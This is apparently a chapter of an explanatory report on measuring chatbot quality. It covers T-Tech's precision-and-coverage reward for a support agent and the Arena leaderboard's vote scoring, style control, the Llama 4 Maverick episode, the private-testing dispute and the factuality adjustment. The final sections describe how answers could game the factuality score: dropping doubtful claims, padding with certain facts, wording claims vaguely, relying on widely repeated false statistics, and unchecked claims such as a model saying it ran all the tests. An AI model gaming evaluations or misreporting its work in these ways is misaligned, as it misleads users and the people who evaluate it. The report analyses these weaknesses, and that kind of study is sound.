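Here p is the share of the answer's claims that the evidence it retrieved supports, and c is the share of the operator's supported claims that the answer covers, adjusted for whether the answer meets the customer's need. These correspond roughly to factual precision and completeness. An answer that is fully supported but covers none of the operator's points scores 0.3, while one that covers all of them but is only half supported scores 0.5. The full reward also includes a bonus for looking up information and penalties for breaking the company's rules or writing too much.

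Earlier versions of the reward show why it needs both parts. The next table gives results on 500 past conversations, with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

| Reward | Text answers with a hallucination or broken rule | Outcomes that met the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Precision and coverage | 32.5% | 68.3% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% |

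With coverage alone, the agent was not penalised for unsupported additions, so it made many. With precision alone, it was less useful to customers. Much of the final version's improvement came from penalties based on mistakes that professional assessors had found in the agent's answers.

T-Tech then compared the agent with its existing bot, which followed fixed scripts, in an eight-day A/B test with about 17,500 conversations for each. Of the agent's conversations, 80.8 per cent closed without a human operator, compared with 63.3 per cent of the bot's. This measure is a proxy, because it includes conversations that customers gave up on. But the rate of repeat contacts within 48 hours was also lower for the agent, at 28.9 per cent compared with 34.1 per cent, which suggests that it solved more problems. Experts found at least one error in 9.3 per cent of the agent's conversations and 25.9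 per cent of the old bot's.

Customers' ratings reflected none of this. Mean satisfaction was 4.38 for the agent and 4.45 for the old bot, and 20.4 per cent of the agent's ratings were negative, compared with 18.8 per cent of the old bot's. Neither difference was statistically significant, and only about one conversation in ten received a rating, so the figures do not show that customers liked the agent less. But a company that released new versions only when satisfaction rose would have kept the old bot.

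The A/B test cannot show how much of the improvement came from the reward, because the agent also had a new underlying model, better documentation and an extra tool. An earlier trial is more informative because it compared the agent with one built on the same model but trained to imitate GPT-5.5's answers. Assessors found unsupported claims in 0.6 per cent of the rewarded agent's answers and 5.0 per cent of the other's. The rewarded agent also closed slightly more conversations without an operator, 84.4 per cent compared with 82.2.

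The same trial included a version that was also rewarded for phrasing replies the way operators usually do. In offline comparisons where the judge had a preference, it favoured this version over the final one 74 per cent of the time. With real customers, this version closed only 78.6 per cent of conversations without an operator, and experts found critical errors in 2.8 per cent of its conversations, three times the final version's rate.

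## Votes on the Arena leaderboard

Arena is a public website where anyone can compare models from different developers, whereas customer ratings such as T-Tech's cover one company's product. The votes on Arena produce a ranking that the industry follows. In April 2025, Meta took second place with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation and did not release. The downloadable version ranked about 30 places lower.

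### How votes become a ranking

The research organisation LMSYS started Arena in 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena, and the site was later called LMArena before taking its current name. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models that the site has picked. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one model, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation should not affect the choice.

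Before voting, some visitors try to identify the models by asking them who they are. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site uses a language model to find such conversations and leaves them out of the ranking. They account for less than 4 per cent of votes.

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, which gives each language model the score that best explains its wins and losses. A simple win rate would favour models that had faced weak opponents. The scores use a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64 per cent of the decisive votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points should win 51 per cent. Models whose confidence intervals overlap can share a rank.

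*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the founding paper, argued that existing tests failed to measure what users prefer. Multiple-choice exams measure little of a model's ability to draft a letter, for example. On Arena, people can also ask new questions every day. By 2025 the site had become the standard way to compare chatbots, and it greatly influenced the press, investors and researchers. A company could announce a new model's high rank on the day the model launched.

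Arena also gave developers data to train on. Under the policy LMSYS (2024) published, a company could test an unreleased model anonymously and receive its rating privately, along with a sample of up to 20 per cent of the votes.

### Style control

In 2024, some users wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* answered that length and formatting were part of the reason. It introduced *style control*, which adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

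P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (A's score − B's score) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headings + γ₄ × bold

Each style feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a length feature of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then put the features on a common scale and estimated the coefficients γ together with the models' scores.

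| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Assuming one unit is a standard deviation, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win 56 per cent of votes between equally strong models, while an answer with one unit more of lists would win only 51 per cent. The coefficient for lists falls by almost three-quarters when the statistical model includes length, so most of voters' apparent preference for lists is a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

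The next table shows how correcting for all four features changed some models' ranks, for all prompts and for a set of harder ones.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

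Effects that are small on average can still greatly change one model's rank. Correcting for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus only to 14th on all prompts, but correcting for formatting alone raised it to 8th.

LMSYS acknowledges that these are correlations and that longer answers may also be better. Working through a problem step by step, for example, makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. Style control uses the same length coefficient for every model, so it discounts useful detail as much as padding, as the length corrections for reward models do. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate length from quality by showing voters the same content at different lengths.

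The correction also doesn't adjust for features it does not count, including emojis, flattery and a confident tone. Its estimates may not apply to other kinds of question either. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently for models with web search, so it made the uncorrected ranking the default for those models. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, and compares the adjusted rankings with outside leaderboards instead of assuming that adjustment makes them better measures of capability.

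Arena has since used the same technique for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026, it began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been using. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised Maverick's second place on the leaderboard. Meta stated in the small print that the result belonged to an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality". This version came fifth with style control.

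Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, gives an example of the model's style. When asked what time it was, the model replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis, although a chatbot with no access to a clock could have said so in one sentence.

On 8 April, Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers themselves. In a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd.

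Style control moved the experimental version down by only three places, so the four features seem to explain little of its advantage over the released one. The rest could have come from emojis and a friendlier tone, or from better conversation. If voters liked the experimental version more, its rank accurately recorded their votes. But it gave developers no information about the model they could download, and many readers would have taken it as evidence of general ability.

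Arena promised to tighten its rules, and *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out those in force in April 2026. A company that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the tested and released models differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. These rules prevent a company from advertising the score of a model that the public can't use, but a company can still tune its public model to win votes.

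### The dispute over private testing

Maverick also drew attention to how many versions a company could try before choosing one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected a sample of battles from January to March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which also submits models to Arena and had complained that the site showed one of them too rarely.

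Testing many variants and publishing only the highest-scoring one is a form of best-of-n selection. It can raise the published score either because the winner happened to get favourable voters or because voters like that variant most.

To measure the effect of chance alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so identical copies would typically differ by about 12 points, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Publishing the better of two such scores would raise the published score by about 6 points on average. They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

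Their simulations suggest larger gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 from testing 20 in another. The size of the gain depends on how much the variants differ in appeal. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require their true scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from 20 implies about 27. Arena objected that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily.

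Arena itself estimates that a company would gain about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, but that this gain disappears as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires, the excess would be about 25 points. An 11-point gain corresponds to winning 51.6 per cent of votes instead of 50. Few users would notice that difference, but it could decide which of two closely matched models ranks first.

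New votes collected after a model's release remove only the part of its score that came from luck. If a company tests 27 personalities for a model and voters prefer the one that uses the most emojis, they will probably still prefer it after the release. Arena regards such a lasting gain as a real improvement in the model, and says it is good to help companies find their best version. Singh and colleagues regard it as a sign that companies are fitting their models to the leaderboard. Which view is right depends on how well votes reflect the quality of an answer.

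The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMSYS had published its policy on anonymous testing in March 2024, so Arena was right that private testing itself was not secret. But Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy was not entirely clear. Willison knew that companies previewed models on the site but was surprised by the scale.

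Another complaint was unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received 30 per cent. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users, and that large companies tend to have several of these models.

Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training set from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but there was little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain with human voters. It does suggest that training on Arena data can improve performance on Arena-style questions without making a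 model better in general.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every private score and allowing each company perhaps three variants at a time. Arena has done neither. Since September 2025, when it has first tested a model anonymously, it has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. If Arena pools 1,000 early votes with 2,000 later ones, a 25-point excess in the early score shrinks to about 8 points.

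### How well voters judge answers

Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. In one case, the winning answer treated a round 9-inch baking tin as equal in size to a rectangular one of 9 by 13 inches, which has nearly twice the area. In another, the winning answer misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz* that the losing answer had placed correctly. Surge AI argues that visitors skim for about two seconds and then vote for length, bold text and emojis.

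The two examples are convincing, but the percentage is hard to interpret. Surge AI does not explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. With only two options, 52 per cent disagreement would mean the votes were no better than coin tosses. With four buttons, some of the disagreement could come from reviewers who clicked "tie" where the voter had a slight preference. Surge AI also sells expert ratings, so it would benefit if developers stopped trusting free votes.

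Another check found much better agreement. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a separate arena for programming, where visitors can run the code that the models write. Two experienced programmers judged 470 of its conversations without seeing the original votes. They agreed with the voters 80 and 86 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83 per cent).

Visitors can probably judge programming answers more easily than most, because they can see at once that a program does not run, while checking a claim about history takes effort. But votes on factual questions do contain some information. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) examined about 7,000 battles between models with web search and scored each answer by how many of the important facts it contained. These completeness scores correlated significantly with the votes.

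Votes that are wrong in the same direction can distort a ranking more than a larger number of random votes. Suppose careful voters would prefer model A to model B 60 per cent of the time, and half of all visitors click at random. A then wins 55 per cent of votes and still ranks first. Now suppose instead that a fifth of visitors always choose the longer answer, the rest vote carefully, and B always writes the longer answer. A wins only 48 per cent and drops to second. Collecting more votes would not correct this ranking but would make it look more certain.

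Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, although Surge AI complains that nobody controls the quality of the votes. This filter can catch people who click at random, but it is unlikely to catch a preference that most voters share.

### The factuality adjustment

On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Arena explained in its announcement that votes may not reflect errors because checking claims by hand is slow. The default ranking still uses votes without fact-checking, so users have to switch the new one on.

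Arena picks battles at random and breaks each answer into individual claims. It keeps only objective claims it can check on the web, such as the age of the American president, and skips opinions and fiction. Several AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using claims whose truth it has already established, then averages the estimates for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a clearer win.

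By the launch, Arena had checked over 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. Answers in ordinary chats made 5 claims on average, and 87 per cent of those claims were true. If errors were independent, half of answers with 5 claims would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would make the true share lower.

The final scores minimise a weighted error:

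(1 − w) × (error in predicting votes) + w × (error in predicting factual comparisons)

The default weight w is 25 per cent, which Arena says makes it practically impossible for an unfactual model to come first. With only two models, the combined result is the weighted average of the vote result and the factual result. If model A wins 60 per cent of votes against B but only 40 per cent of factual comparisons, its combined result is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55 per cent, so it stays ahead. It would fall behind only if its factual result were below 20 per cent. A model with 52 per cent of votes would fall behind if its factual result were below 44 per cent. The adjustment can therefore reorder models that are close together, as the leaders often are, but a model that voters clearly prefer can stay ahead even if it is much less accurate.

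Most of the top models lose points as the weight on facts rises. OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models tend to gain or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models tend to lose or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall heavily.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference and factuality scores. If voters reliably noticed errors, the correlation should be stronger, although it compares whole models and so can't be used to tell how often a voter chose the less accurate of two answers. Over time, preference scores have risen for nearly every company, while only OpenAI's flagship models have become steadily more factual. This resembles the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy improves while the target stays the same. Some of the gain in preference may come from real progress in other skills, such as following instructions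 or writing code.

### Gaming the factuality score

Under Arena's scoring, a model that makes no factual claims can never lose a factual comparison. If only the other answer makes claims, the comparison is a tie when those claims are mostly true, and the answer without claims wins when they are mostly false. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) accepts that answers without claims would be "completely useless". Arena relies on voters to mark them down, and votes carry three-quarters of the weight.

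Voters can do this when an answer is obviously empty, but a single missing claim is harder to notice. Suppose an answer makes nine claims that each have a 95 per cent probability of being true, and a tenth, about a possible drug interaction, with a probability of 60 per cent. The average is 91.5 per cent. Dropping the tenth claim raises it to 95 per cent, and a reader who didn't know about the interaction would not notice. The factuality score measures only precision, so it doesn't detect the omission. T-Tech avoided this problem in its support agent by also rewarding coverage of the facts that human operators had given.

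A developer could also keep the doubtful claim and add ten facts that nobody doubts, each with a 99 per cent probability of being true. This would raise the original answer's average to about 95 per cent and make the answer longer, which voters tend to like. Wording the doubtful claim vaguely could also keep it out of the average, because Arena skips claims that are too ambiguous to check.

Arena's checker counts a claim as true if credible sources on the internet support it, so a model could pass the check with a "zombie statistic", a false figure that even reputable publications repeat. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found such statistics in a small review of chatbot conversations. The score also does not cover claims about the conversation itself, such as a model's statement that it has run all the tests on a program.

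There is no evidence yet that developers have tried any of this, and they have less reason to while the adjustment is off by default. Checking answers for completeness would make it harder. Arena could list the facts that a good answer needs, as *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* did for search questions, and score answers on how many of those facts they contain and how many of their claims are true.

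Arena has already had to fix some of its newer automatic measures. Steerability, for example, scored models working as agents by how often they fixed a mistake after a user corrected them. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and one that made none earned nothing. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure to count every turn it could judge, including turns that needed no correction.
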